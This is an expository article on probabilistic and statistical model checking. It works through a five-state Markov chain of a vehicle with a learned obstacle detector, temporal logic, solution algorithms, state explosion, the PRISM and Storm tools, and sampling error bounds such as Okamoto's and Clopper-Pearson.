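# Stochastic and Statistical Model Checking, and Their Use on Systems with Learned Components

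## Probabilistic systems, temporal properties and learned components

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a system has a precisely stated property. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, writes the property in a formal language, and runs a program called a model checker that searches the states for a violation. If there is one, the program can usually print a path that leads to it. In a typical example, an engineer checks a lift controller for the property that, after someone calls the lift to a floor, it arrives there at most twice before its doors open there. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for founding the field in the early 1980s. Engineers have used the method most on hardware designs.

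Many systems also behave randomly. Networks lose messages, sensors are noisy, parts wear out, and some algorithms make random choices by design. Nearly every bad event is possible in such a system, so it is more useful to ask how likely an event is than whether it can happen. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the first algorithms for computing these probabilities to the 1980s, when researchers were struggling to prove randomised algorithms correct, especially those with several processes running at once. Later users applied the technique to airbags, heart pacemakers, football tactics and the Bluetooth protocol, where the models had more than ten billion states.

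The literature uses both "probabilistic model checking" and "stochastic model checking" for this technique. *Stochastic Model Checking* (2007) has the same three authors as that 2025 survey, and the website for their software lists it as a tutorial on probabilistic model checking. "Statistical model checking" is a different method, which estimates the probability from sampled runs.

### Markov chains and the running example

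A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each to the next. Time advances in steps, the probabilities of the moves out of any state add up to 1, and these probabilities depend only on the present state.

One example is a vehicle that approaches an obstacle and relies on an image detector to detect it. The chain has five states: "approach", "late", "braking", "stopped" and "collided".

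| From | To | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| approach | braking | 0.9 | the detector picks up the obstacle |
| approach | late | 0.1 | the detector misses it |
| late | braking | 0.8 | the detector picks it up after all |
| late | collided | 0.2 | the vehicle hits the obstacle |
| braking | stopped | 0.95 | the vehicle stops safely |
| braking | approach | 0.05 | the detector loses track of the obstacle |

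The states "stopped" and "collided" have no transitions to other states. By convention, the modeller gives each one a transition back to itself with probability 1, so that every run in the model continues forever. PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, adds these loops by default to any state that has no outgoing transitions, and issues a warning.

This crude model contains no distances or speeds. A real vehicle that has lost track of the obstacle and returned to "approach" is nearer to it than it was the first time, but the chain uses the same probability of 0.9. A modeller can include some of this history by splitting "approach" into two states, "first approach" and "second approach", with different probabilities, though this makes the model larger.

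A trace is the sequence of states in one run, and its probability is the product of its transition probabilities. The trace "approach, braking, stopped" has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so about 86 runs in 100 follow it. The trace "approach, braking, approach, late, collided" has probability 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0009.

Infinitely many traces end in a collision, because the vehicle can lose track and return to "approach" any number of times. We therefore can't find the probability of ever colliding by listing these traces and adding up their probabilities, but we can find it by solving a short set of equations. Stochastic model checking consists largely of solving such equations for models far too big to write out by hand.

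### Choices, strategies and rewards

A Markov chain needs a probability for every move, but sometimes these probabilities are unknown, such as how likely an attacker is to try a given trick or which of two processes a computer will run first. A Markov decision process allows a choice of action in each state instead, and the chosen action fixes the probabilities of the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, defines a Markov decision process as a finite set of states with a starting state, a finite set of actions, a function that turns a state and an available action into a probability distribution over next states, and labels that mark the states of interest. A Markov chain is the special case with one choice per state.

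According to PRISM's manual, this is the model to use when there are decisions to optimise, or when the scheduler or the environment is unknown. The mathematics is nearly the same for both uses, but the analyst looks for the best choices when the designer controls them and the worst when they depend on an attacker or the weather.

The rule that picks the action is called a strategy (a policy in reinforcement learning, and a scheduler in some of the older literature). It may depend on the whole history of the run or only on the current state. If the vehicle in "late" could either brake hard or swerve, with no probability assigned to either, the probability of colliding would be undefined until a strategy was chosen. Choosing one, such as "always swerve", turns the decision process into an ordinary Markov chain with a definite probability of collision.

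Volk and colleagues analyze a children's board game, Orchard, in which players try to pick four pieces each of four kinds of fruit before a raven reaches the trees. Four faces of the die each name a fruit, one moves the raven, and one shows a basket, which lets the player pick any fruit. Only the basket involves a choice. The full game has about 22,500 states, and the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. In a smaller version with two kinds of fruit, a player who throws the basket at one point has a winning chance of 19/24 (about 0.79) after taking the better fruit and 20/27 (about 0.74) after taking the other. Volk and colleagues also found a good strategy short enough to remember, which amounts to picking whichever fruit has the most pieces left.

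With rewards, these models can be used to compute averages as well as probabilities. A reward is a number that the modeller attaches to a state or action, and rewards add up along the trace. A reward that stands for something unwelcome is called a cost. With a reward of 1 for every throw of the die, Volk and colleagues computed that a game of Orchard lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, depending on the strategy. For the vehicle, a reward of 1 on every entry into "late" would give the expected number of late detections per obstacle.

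PRISM defines the expected reward up to a target as infinite whenever the probability of reaching that target is below 1. The expected number of steps until the vehicle stops is therefore infinite, because the vehicle sometimes collides instead of stopping as intended. The sensible query is the expected number of steps until the vehicle has either stopped or collided.

### Properties in temporal logic

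English is too ambiguous for a model checker. "The vehicle brakes after seeing the obstacle" could mean that it brakes at the next step, within a second, or eventually. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula is true or false of a single trace. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has four main operators: X ("at the next step"), F ("eventually", from "finally"), G ("always", from "globally") and U ("until").

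Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) sets thresholds on the probability that a temporal statement holds. Hansson and Jonsson proposed it for Markov chains in 1994, and others soon extended it to Markov decision processes. A PCTL formula is true or false of a state because it concerns all the possible paths from that state, weighted by their probabilities.

Here are two formulas in LTL and one in PCTL, each with a reading in English:

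- `F collided`: "the vehicle eventually collides."
- `(not late) U stopped`: "the vehicle stops safely, and up to that moment it is never late."
- `P<=0.05 [ F collided ]`: "the probability that the vehicle ever collides is at most 5%."

The trace "approach, braking, stopped" makes the first formula false and the second true. On "approach, late, braking, stopped", both are false because the vehicle avoided the obstacle but was late on the way. No single trace, even one with a collision, can determine whether the PCTL formula is true, and a thousand safe runs would not prove it either.

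Recorded traces also end, whereas LTL in its usual form describes infinite runs. If a recording stops while the vehicle is still braking, we cannot tell whether `F collided` would have come true. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for verifying systems with learned components, therefore considers only finite traces, so that a test can always decide whether the formula held. This restriction matters little for the vehicle, because with probability 1 every run eventually reaches "stopped" or "collided". It would matter much more for a server that should never go down.

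The PCTL formula above gets a yes or a no. To get the probability itself, a PRISM user writes `P=? [ F collided ]`. The probability also answers the yes-or-no question, but not the reverse. The yes or no can take much less computation, for instance when the collision rate in a modest sample of runs is already far below 5%. Close to the threshold, however, the yes-or-no answer is fragile. At its standard precision of one millionth, Storm computes 0.6314 as the best winning probability in Orchard. When Volk and colleagues relaxed the precision to 0.1, the result was 0.5815, which is within the tolerance but gives the wrong answer to whether the players can reach 60%.

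A Markov decision process leaves some choices unresolved, so PRISM treats a probability threshold as a claim about all strategies for making those choices. For example, `P<0.01 [ F "error" ]` holds only if the probability of an error is below 1% under every strategy. The plain `P=?` query has no single answer for such a model, so the user has to ask for the maximum or minimum probability instead.

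Safety rules are often stated as thresholds. Vin and colleagues describe a hypothetical regulator who requires an automatic emergency brake to keep the car at least a set distance from the car in front, in at least a given percentage of cases and with a given confidence. The percentage is a probability threshold like those in PCTL, and the confidence level is needed because the evidence would come from a limited number of test runs.

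### Learning-enabled components

So far the detector has been modelled as a pair of numbers, 0.9 and 0.8. In a real vehicle it would be a neural network, which is a learning-enabled component, meaning a part of the system whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written as rules by a programmer. Neural controllers, which turn sensor readings into steering or throttle commands, are another common kind. Ordinary verification compares a program with its specification, which is difficult for a learned component because both its internal logic and its intended behaviour are hard to state precisely.

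The specification is the more basic problem. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects, distances and time, while a detector receives pixels. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian, which is why a network has to be trained to detect one. The emergency brake of Vin and colleagues combines sensors that have guarantees with one that does not. Its radar has a guaranteed error bound if the car in front is wide enough, and its laser has one if there is no rain or snow. The designers expect the third sensor, a camera with a learned model, to work well, but it has no guarantee.

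A trained network also has no readable logic. An engineer can read a rule such as "below this distance, brake fully" and prove properties of it, but a network is a large table of numbers, none of which is labelled "pedestrian". *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes the choice between explicit rules and machine learning as a compromise, because rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned components typically scale better.

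The 0.9 in the example also depends on the inputs the detector meets. It might be 0.99 on a clear morning and 0.6 in fog, so the figure describes the detector together with some mix of roads and weather, and it changes when the mix does. This is one reason why, in the view of Zheng and colleagues, a strong benchmark score for a component does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. Retraining adds to the problem because, as Vin and colleagues note, even a small update can invalidate all earlier analysis.

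In Orchard, a small error in the probabilities can matter a lot. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die vary by 1/36 around the fair value of 1/6, the best achievable chance of winning ranged from 0.43, with the die set against the players, to 0.80, with the die in their favour. These changes to the die's probabilities made a much larger difference than how well the players chose. A detection rate estimated from a few weeks of road tests could easily be wrong by 1/36, which is less than three percentage points.

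An analyst can still study the system probabilistically by treating the detector as a source of random errors, measuring how often they occur, and checking the system around it, as in the five-state chain. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a similar framework, which its developers applied to mobile robots and to a system for keeping drivers attentive in partly automated cars. But the result can be no more accurate than the measured error rates, and the analysis assumes that the next error depends only on the current state. That assumption may not hold, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat will quite likely miss the same pedestrian a moment later.

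### Three ways to an answer

There are three main ways to find the probability of a collision. Stochastic model checking computes it over every state of a model, statistical model checking estimates it from sampled runs, and a third approach learns a model from recorded traces and then checks that model. PRISM's *Introduction* lists the first two, as exhaustive search with numerical solution and as a simulation engine for approximate results. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) examines the third, but only for Markov chains, because most learning algorithms at the time produced only those.

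The three methods require different inputs. Computation needs a trustworthy model with all its probabilities, sampling needs a system or simulator that can be run as often as required, and learning needs only old recordings. They also produce different errors. Computation adds a numerical error, which can be very small, to any error in the model. Sampling may draw unrepresentative runs, and learning can give a precise answer about a Markov chain that the real system does not follow. The methods also differ in how well they handle very large systems, failures so rare that no sample contains one, and choices with no assigned probability.

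## The case for computing the probability over every state

Some failures are too rare for testing to find. In the vehicle example, the vehicle may lose track of the obstacle twice and then collide: "approach, braking, approach, braking, approach, late, collided". This trace has a probability of about 1 in 25,000, so a thousand test runs have only about a 4% chance of including it. The main argument for stochastic model checking is that its result includes every trace the model allows at its exact probability, however long or unlikely the trace is.

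Hansson and Jonsson titled their 1994 paper on PCTL *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability*, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues list the performance and reliability of computer networks among the early motivations for such work. Safety engineers also need this kind of analysis. In the airbag study, the analysts checked two competing designs against the relevant standards and traced the exact causes of each violation.

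### From a graph to a set of equations

To answer `P=? [ F collided ]`, a model checker first searches the graph of possible moves backwards from "collided", ignoring the probabilities. This search reaches "late", "approach" and "braking" but not "stopped", so the probability of a collision from "stopped" is exactly 0. A second search finds the states from which a collision is certain, here only "collided" itself.

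These searches are often much faster than the numerical work that follows, as Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues note in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2026), and they sometimes make that work unnecessary. For example, if a player can retry after every failed attempt, success has probability 1, however small the chance of success on a single attempt.

The graph search also prevents a wrong answer. The loop at "stopped" gives the equation x = x, which any number satisfies. If the model checker kept this equation, a collision probability of 1 in every state would satisfy all the equations.

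The next step is to write one equation for each remaining state. The probability of a collision from a state is the average of the probabilities from its successors, weighted by how likely each move is:

- approach = 0.9 × braking + 0.1 × late
- late = 0.8 × braking + 0.2
- braking = 0.05 × approach

The 0.2 comes from the direct move to "collided", where the probability is 1. The move from "braking" to "stopped" adds nothing. If p is the probability from "approach", substituting the other two equations into the first gives p = 0.049p + 0.02, so p = 0.02/0.951, or about 0.0210. The probability is 0.2008 from "late" and 0.0011 from "braking".

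In the equation for p, 0.02 is the probability that the vehicle collides without returning to "approach", and 0.049 is the probability that it returns to "approach". Traces that end in a collision after no returns have a total probability of 0.02, those with one return 0.049 × 0.02, those with two returns 0.049² × 0.02, and so on. This infinite series sums to 0.02/0.951, which is the solution of the equation, so one equation covers infinitely many traces.

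### Repeated substitution and deadlines

Three equations are easy to solve by hand. For millions, most tools use value iteration, which starts with a guess of 0 for every unknown, puts the guesses into the right-hand sides to get better ones, and repeats. Here are the first rounds for the vehicle:

| Round | approach | late | braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 |
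| 3 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0209 | 0.2008 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.02098 | 0.2008 | 0.001045 |
| exact solution | 0.02103 | 0.20084 | 0.001052 |

The values rise towards the solution and never pass it. The tool needs a rule for when to stop, and for years many tools used one that could give badly wrong results.

In practice, tools use each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next round. If the tool updates "late" before "approach", it computes 0.02 for "approach" in the first round instead of the second. The order of updates therefore affects the speed. Hartmanns and colleagues found that a random order made value iteration two to eight times slower than the default, which starts with the states closest to the end.

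In the plain version shown in the table, the value after n rounds is the probability of a collision within n steps. The answer to the query `P=? [ F<=4 collided ]`, the probability of a collision within four steps, is therefore the entry for round 4, 0.0209. This is the sum of the probabilities of just two traces, the direct one (0.02) and the one with a single loss of tracking (0.0009). When a property has a step limit, the limit determines the number of rounds, so the tool does not need a heuristic for when to stop.

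Later researchers extended the method to continuous time. In a continuous-time Markov chain, each move has a rate, and the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. Suppose the detector recovers from "late" at a rate of 4 per second and the vehicle hits the obstacle at a rate of 1 per second. Recovery then comes first with probability 4/5, which matches the 0.8 in the example. The equations for the probability of ever colliding stay the same.

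The calculation takes more work when the deadline is in seconds. The standard method replaces the chain with an equivalent one in which moves happen at a single common rate, and some moves leave the state unchanged. The tool computes the probability of a collision within each number of moves, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by the chance of exactly that many moves in the time allowed. CSL, a logic from the late 1990s, can express properties with such deadlines, for example that the probability of a server taking more than a second to respond is at most 0.02. A 2007 tutorial by Kwiatkowska and colleagues gives the algorithms for both kinds of chain.

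### Nested formulas and properties with memory

One PCTL formula can contain another. For example, `P>=0.85 [ X P<=0.01 [ F collided ] ]` means "with probability at least 85%, the risk of collision from the next state is at most 1%."

The PCTL algorithm first labels the states where the inner formula is true, which are "braking" and "stopped". Then it computes the probability of moving from each state to a labelled state in one step. This is 0.9 from "approach", 0.95 from "braking" and 0.8 from "late". The whole formula is therefore true at "approach" and "braking" but false at "late". It is also true at "stopped", which loops back to itself, and false at "collided".

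LTL formulas can depend on parts of a run's history that the current state does not record. For example, the state "approach" does not show whether the vehicle has been late before, so it is not enough to check "the vehicle is late at least twice". An automaton, a small machine that follows the trace, records only the history that the formula needs. For this formula it has three states: no late detections so far, one, and two or more.

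The model checker combines the chain and the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs such as "approach, with one late detection so far". Only nine pairs can occur up to the second late detection. The original question is now about reaching a particular state, so the same equations apply. The probability of at least one late detection is 0.1/0.955, and the probability of another after that is 0.004/0.955. The probability of at least two is therefore the product of these, about 0.00044.

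Checking properties of endless behaviour, such as "the server always eventually answers", requires another graph search. With probability 1, a run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of states, never leaves it, and visits every state in it infinitely often. The model checker finds the groups that satisfy the formula and computes the probability of reaching one. In a Markov decision process, it looks for end components, which are sets of states within which some strategy can keep the run forever.

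According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), an earlier survey by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, the worst-case complexity of checking a decision process is doubly exponential in the length of the formula but only polynomial in the size of the model. Most formulas are short, so the size of the model is usually the bigger problem.

### The worst case over all strategies

Suppose that at "approach" the vehicle can also choose to go fast, in which case the detector misses the obstacle with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. The model is now a Markov decision process. If the vehicle always goes fast, the equation becomes p = 0.047p + 0.06, so p = 0.06/0.953, or about 0.0630. If it always goes at normal speed, the probability of a collision is still 0.0210.

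There are infinitely many other strategies. The vehicle might start at normal speed and go fast after losing track of the obstacle once, which gives 0.0231, or it might toss a coin each time. None of them gives a probability below 0.0210 or above 0.0630. When the question is about reaching a state or about an expected reward, the strategies with one fixed action per state always include a best one and a worst one, so the analysis needs to consider only these. They may not be enough when a property has a limited budget. In Orchard, as Volk and colleagues explain, a player who has to win within a set number of rounds may need a strategy that depends on the history of the game.

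Even with one fixed action per state, a model with two actions in each of 100 states has 2^100 strategies, far too many to try one by one. There are three main ways to avoid this:

- Value iteration works as before, but in each round it takes the largest value among the available actions, or the smallest if the user wants the minimum.
- Policy iteration solves the equations for one strategy, switches any action that could be improved, and repeats. If it starts with "always normal speed", it finds that going fast once would raise the risk from 0.0210 to 0.0610. It switches to "always fast", gets 0.0630, and finds nothing more to change.
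- Linear programming turns each action into an inequality. For the vehicle, p must be at least 0.049p + 0.02 and at least 0.047p + 0.06. The smallest number that satisfies both is 0.0630.

Linear programming is the only one of the three known to run in polynomial time; the other two can take exponential time in the worst case. Yet Hartmanns and colleagues found that it was almost always slower on their benchmarks, even with modern commercial solvers. They concluded that no method is best for every model, and recommended value iteration as a default, including the variant that guesses an upper bound and then checks it. On the full Orchard game, Volk and colleagues found that value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration took 0.24 seconds, and that both gave the same winning probability to six decimal places.

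The strategy that produces the worst case can be as useful as the worst-case value itself. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a security study in which researchers modelled an attacker trying to discover a PIN through a programming interface. The attacker's best strategies were unexpected sequences of calls to that interface. For communication protocols, the same kind of analysis gives the worst expected performance over every order in which the processes might run.

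One objection is that "all strategies" includes some that use information nobody would have. In an Orchard variant where somebody steals random fruit before the game starts, players win with probability 0.6657 if they can see the trees and 0.6599 if they cannot. The difference is small here, but a worst case that assumes an attacker who sees the whole state could be much too pessimistic. Analysts can use a partially observable Markov decision process to restrict strategies to what the player observes. These models are much harder to check, and for some questions no algorithm can work on all of them.

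### What the answer guarantees

The calculation accounts for every possible trace, so its result is exact for the model, apart from numerical error. If the maximum probability of a collision is 0.0630, no strategy in the model can make a collision more likely than that.

But the result does not show that the model matches the real world. If the real chance of recovering from "late" is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the probability of a collision at normal speed is 0.0315, about 50% higher than the computed figure. The calculation also covers only the paths that the modeller included, and the five-state model leaves out brake failures and second obstacles.

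The case for computation is therefore strongest when the designer sets the probabilities. In a randomised algorithm, the chance that a coin toss comes up heads is part of the program. In 2005 McIver and Morgan studied a randomised algorithm that a ring of computers uses to recover from errors, and conjectured which starting positions lead to the longest average recovery. They supported the conjecture with probabilistic model checking, which could confirm it only for particular rings. Covering rings of every size required a proof, which other researchers found more than ten years later.

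With physical systems, analysts have to find other evidence that the model is right. For one biological signalling pathway, researchers later compared the computed results with laboratory experiments. Researchers studying Bluetooth checked several versions of their model to see how much the answer depended on their assumptions and on the protocol version. Model checking can also expose errors in earlier calculations. Researchers who used it on NAND multiplexing, a circuit design meant to tolerate defective parts, found a flaw in a previous analysis.

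### State explosion

A model checker can also fail to give any answer. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists running out of computational resources as one of the three possible outcomes of a check. This happens because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as state explosion. Ten independent copies of the five-state vehicle have 5^10 combined states, or about 9.8 million. Twenty copies have about 95 trillion, and storing one eight-byte number per state would take more than 760 terabytes.

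The same thing happens in Orchard, a game for small children. Each of the four trees can have zero to four pieces of fruit left, which gives 625 combinations, and the raven can be in six positions. That makes 3,750 situations before a throw, but one cannot occur because the trees cannot all be empty when the raven arrives. The game is still going on in 3,120 of these situations, and for each of them the model has six more states, one for each result of the die, which adds 18,720. The total is 22,469 states, and a fifth tree would multiply this by more than five.

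One reply is to store the model more compactly. A decision diagram represents the transitions as a graph of small decisions about the variables and shares identical parts. Volk and colleagues stored Orchard's 44,954 transitions in a diagram with 946 nodes. This symbolic storage works best when the model is very regular, as many protocols are. But the probabilities are often much less regular than the transitions, and may need an ordinary array with one number per state.

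Another approach is to merge equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if they agree on the property of interest and each can match the other's moves with the same probabilities. With ten identical vehicles, it often matters only how many vehicles are in each state, which reduces 9.8 million states to 1,001. In Orchard, merging removed 95% of the states. But on almost all of the benchmarks that Hartmanns and colleagues tested, finding the equivalent states took more time than merging them saved. Merging can still be worthwhile if the user wants to ask many questions about the same model.

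Partial exploration builds only the states that matter most. Suppose a modeller gave every return to "approach" its own copy of the states, making the model infinite. A tool could build only the first two approaches, where collisions have a total probability of 0.0210. The vehicle reaches a third approach with probability 0.0024, so the total collision probability is at most 0.0234, even if every such run ends in a collision. The tool can report the range from 0.0210 to 0.0234 without building the rest. According to Hartmanns and colleagues, partial exploration can make the analysis faster or slower, depending on the structure of the model.

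These methods make some enormous models manageable, including the Bluetooth ones, but they all depend on the model having a helpful structure. A model of twenty different vehicles that interact in irregular ways may still be too large for them.

### PRISM and Storm today

According to PRISM's 2024 conference slides, its development began in Birmingham in 1998, and the first public release followed in 2001. By 2024, it supported 12 types of probabilistic model and had a collection of more than 400 case studies. Storm is about ten years old and has a reputation for speed. Its developers made it modular so that researchers could easily add new algorithms. It can read models written in PRISM's language, so users do not have to commit to one tool.

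Both tools are still changing quickly. The current version of PRISM, 4.11, came out on 9 October 2026 and added linear programming for Markov decision processes and better support for rewards, including discounted rewards, which count for less the later they come. Storm's September 2025 release had already added discounted properties and made the Python version installable with a single command.

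Recent versions of Storm have also expanded support for interval models, which allow a range for each probability, as with the die in Orchard. Storm's March 2026 release added interval Markov chains, and its May 2026 release added bounded model checking, which looks only a limited number of steps ahead, for interval chains and decision processes. Intervals partly answer the objection that nobody knows the exact probabilities, though somebody still has to justify the ranges. The May release also added UMB, a binary file format that PRISM can also read and write.

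Users increasingly build these tools into larger programs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software reruns a model checker to choose a strategy as the map changes. In a sea trial, underwater vehicles used strategies computed this way to collect data from sensors, and did better than with existing hand-designed strategies.

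## The case for sampling runs of the system

Twenty different vehicles with five states each have about 95 trillion combined states, but a program that simulates them only has to store twenty current states. It can estimate the probability of a collision by simulating a few thousand runs and dividing the number that contain a collision by the total. Statistical model checking adds a temporal logic formula that defines exactly which runs count, and a statistical method that gives an error margin for the estimate and a limit on how often the error may exceed it.

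*Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) proposed sampling runs to check CSL formulas on systems too complicated for numerical analysis. The method only requires a way to generate runs of the system. Younes and Simmons were mainly interested in models where several clocks run at once and waiting times can follow any distribution. Suppose a brake always takes between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds to respond. An exponential waiting time can't represent this because it allows every possible delay, so the usual equations for continuous-time Markov chains no longer apply. A simulator can still generate runs by drawing each delay at random from that range.

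Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) started from the problem of state explosion in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*. They worked with ordinary Markov chains that were too large to store, and estimated the probability that a property holds, whereas Younes and Simmons tested that probability against a threshold.

### Simulate, check, count

To estimate the probability of a collision within four steps, `P=? [ F<=4 collided ]`, a statistical model checker repeats the first three of these steps and then does the fourth:

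1. Simulate a run from the starting state, picking each move at random with the model's probabilities.
2. Decide whether the formula is true of the trace.
3. If it is, add 1 to a counter. Discard the trace.
4. Divide the counter by the number of runs, and calculate the possible error.

The program never builds the state space. It generates each next state from the model's description when a run gets there, and it never needs more than one trace in memory. Hérault and colleagues compared their tool, APMC, with PRISM on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which philosophers around a table share forks and each needs two forks to eat. They checked that whenever a philosopher is hungry, some philosopher eventually eats. Both tools ran on the same PC, which had 512 MB of memory:

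| Philosophers | States | Time for sampling | Time for PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 770 | 35 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 4.2 billion | 125 s | 12 s |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 387 s | 137 s |
| 25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 531 s | 2,470 s |
| 30 | not reported | 823 s | out of memory |
| 100 | not reported | 8,364 s | out of memory |

The number of runs was the same in every row. Sampling took longer with more philosophers because the runs were longer, from 20 steps for three philosophers to 148 for a hundred, and each state included more philosophers. PRISM, with its compact symbolic storage, was faster for up to 20 philosophers but ran out of memory beyond that.

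The comparison makes sampling look better than it is in one respect. The property was that somebody eats with probability 1, which exhaustive search can establish but no sample can. With the error of 0.01 that Hérault and colleagues chose, even if somebody eats in every sampled run, the result shows only that the probability is at least 0.99.

Sampling is also easy to spread over many computers because the runs are independent. Hérault and colleagues found that doubling the number of machines halved the time. A year later, Guirado, Hérault and colleagues reported in *Distribution, approximation and probabilistic model checking* (2005) that APMC scaled to clusters of more than 500 machines.

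Speed can be a reason to sample even when the model would fit in memory. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) write in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that statistical tools can easily beat exhaustive ones in competitions that accept answers with a small chance of error.

### When a run can stop

*On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) lists three requirements for sampling. The runs must follow a well-defined probability distribution. Each run must end after a finite time, with the formula decided. The model must have no unresolved choices, unless the analyst supplies a strategy for them.

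Formulas with a step limit always meet the requirement about ending. For example, `F<=4 collided` is either true or false after four steps, whatever the vehicle does later. Younes and Simmons therefore allowed only formulas with a time limit.

Without a limit on its length, a run may never show whether the property holds. If a server has not answered after a million steps, it might still answer on the next one. The vehicle is an easy case because a simulator can detect that "stopped" and "collided" only lead back to themselves. Most of the standard benchmark models have similar endings, as Budde and colleagues point out. In other models, a run can get trapped in a large group of states. To detect this, the simulator has to store the states it has visited, possibly all the states in the model, so sampling loses its memory advantage.

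One crude solution is to cut off long runs. According to the *Statistical Model Checking* page of its manual, PRISM limits runs to 10,000 steps by default. It reports an error if any run reaches the limit with the formula undecided.

Hérault and colleagues instead restricted the formulas to ones that stay true once they become true, such as `F collided`. If every run stops after a fixed number of steps, the estimated probability can be too low but, apart from sampling error, not too high. Such an estimate can confirm that a message arrives with probability at least 0.99, but not that a collision has probability at most 0.05. The collision bound requires runs long enough to include nearly all the collisions, and the necessary length can grow exponentially with the number of states.

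*On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2005) introduced a way to check formulas that set no limit on the length of a run. At each state of the main run, the algorithm samples extra runs to find out whether the goal is still reachable. These extra runs end at random, typically with a probability of 0.1 at every state. If 459 extra runs all miss the goal, the algorithm can conclude, with an error rate of 1%, that such a run has at most a 1% chance of reaching it. It then treats the goal as unreachable and ends the main run.

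However, the algorithm's guarantee weakens as the number of states grows. Ending runs at random lowers the chance of reaching the goal, in the worst case by a factor of 0.9 for every state in the model, so the guarantee doesn't cover models in which some state has a small but positive chance of reaching it. With these settings, "small" means up to 0.017 for a five-state model. With 44 states or more, the limit is above 1, so the guarantee excludes every model in which the goal is reachable. Sen and colleagues suggest a much lower stopping probability for large models, but this makes the runs longer.

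*Statistical verification of probabilistic properties with unbounded until* (Younes, Clarke and Zuliani, 2010) gives two other solutions. One starts with a graph search, as stochastic model checking does, and stops simulated runs at any state from which the goal is unreachable. This suits large Markov chains that can be searched quickly but are slow to solve numerically. The other ends runs at random and gives more weight to those that continue, to make up for the ones it ended. It needs no knowledge of the model's structure, but the error is harder to control.

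### How many runs an estimate needs

An estimate from sampled runs usually comes with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The user chooses an error, such as 0.01, and a confidence level, such as 95%. The estimate must then be within 0.01 of the true probability in at least 95% of repeated analyses. Budde and colleagues call a method sound only if this holds for every possible true probability, not just on average over all of them.

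The simplest way to get this guarantee is to use a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. Let p be the true probability that the formula holds in a run, k the number of runs sampled, and p̂ the share of those runs in which it holds. The chance that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²).

One standard proof goes as follows. Let X be 1 if the formula is true of a run and 0 if it is false, and let t be any positive number. The average of e^(t(X − p)) is at most e^(t²/8), whatever p is. Multiply these exponentials over all k runs. Because the runs are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is at most e^(kt²/8). If p̂ is too high by ε or more, the product is at least e^(tkε). A positive quantity is at least c times its average with probability at most 1/c, so the probability that p̂ is too high by ε or more is at most e^(kt²/8 − tkε). This bound is smallest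 when t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2kε²).

The estimate can be too low just as easily, which doubles the bound. If δ is the accepted chance of error, 0.05 for 95% confidence, then 2e^(−2kε²) must be at most δ. Solving for k gives

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this comes to 18,445 runs. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number only to 26,492, but halving the error quadruples it. Hérault and colleagues originally used a weaker bound that requires eight times as many runs as Okamoto's. With their settings, an error of 0.01 and a δ of one in ten billion, it requires about 949,000 runs instead of 119,000.

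The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the same 18,445 runs are enough for the five-state vehicle and for the 25-philosopher system, which has 10^24 states. Each run of the larger system does take longer.

Okamoto's bound is safe but wasteful, because it gives the same margin whatever the runs show. Budde and colleagues recommend two other sound methods, the Clopper-Pearson interval and the Wilson score interval with continuity correction. Here is how the three compare at 95% confidence:

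| Method | Runs for an error of 0.01 | Interval after 21 collisions in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto | 18,445 | 0% to 6.4% |
| Wilson with continuity correction | 9,700 | 1.3% to 3.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 9,701 | 1.3% to 3.2% |

After the same thousand runs, either of the other methods shows clearly that the collision probability is below 5%, but Okamoto's bound leaves this uncertain.

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every collision probability for which the observed count would not be unusually high or low. The chance of seeing 21 or fewer collisions is 2.5% at the interval's upper end, 3.2%, and the chance of seeing 21 or more is 2.5% at its lower end. The method works for any number of independent runs because it calculates these chances exactly from the binomial distribution.

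The Wilson interval follows the same idea but replaces the exact formula with a bell curve. It contains every candidate probability that is within about two standard deviations of the observed rate, using the standard deviation that the candidate would produce. The continuity correction widens the interval slightly because the bell curve is smooth but the number of collisions is always a whole number.

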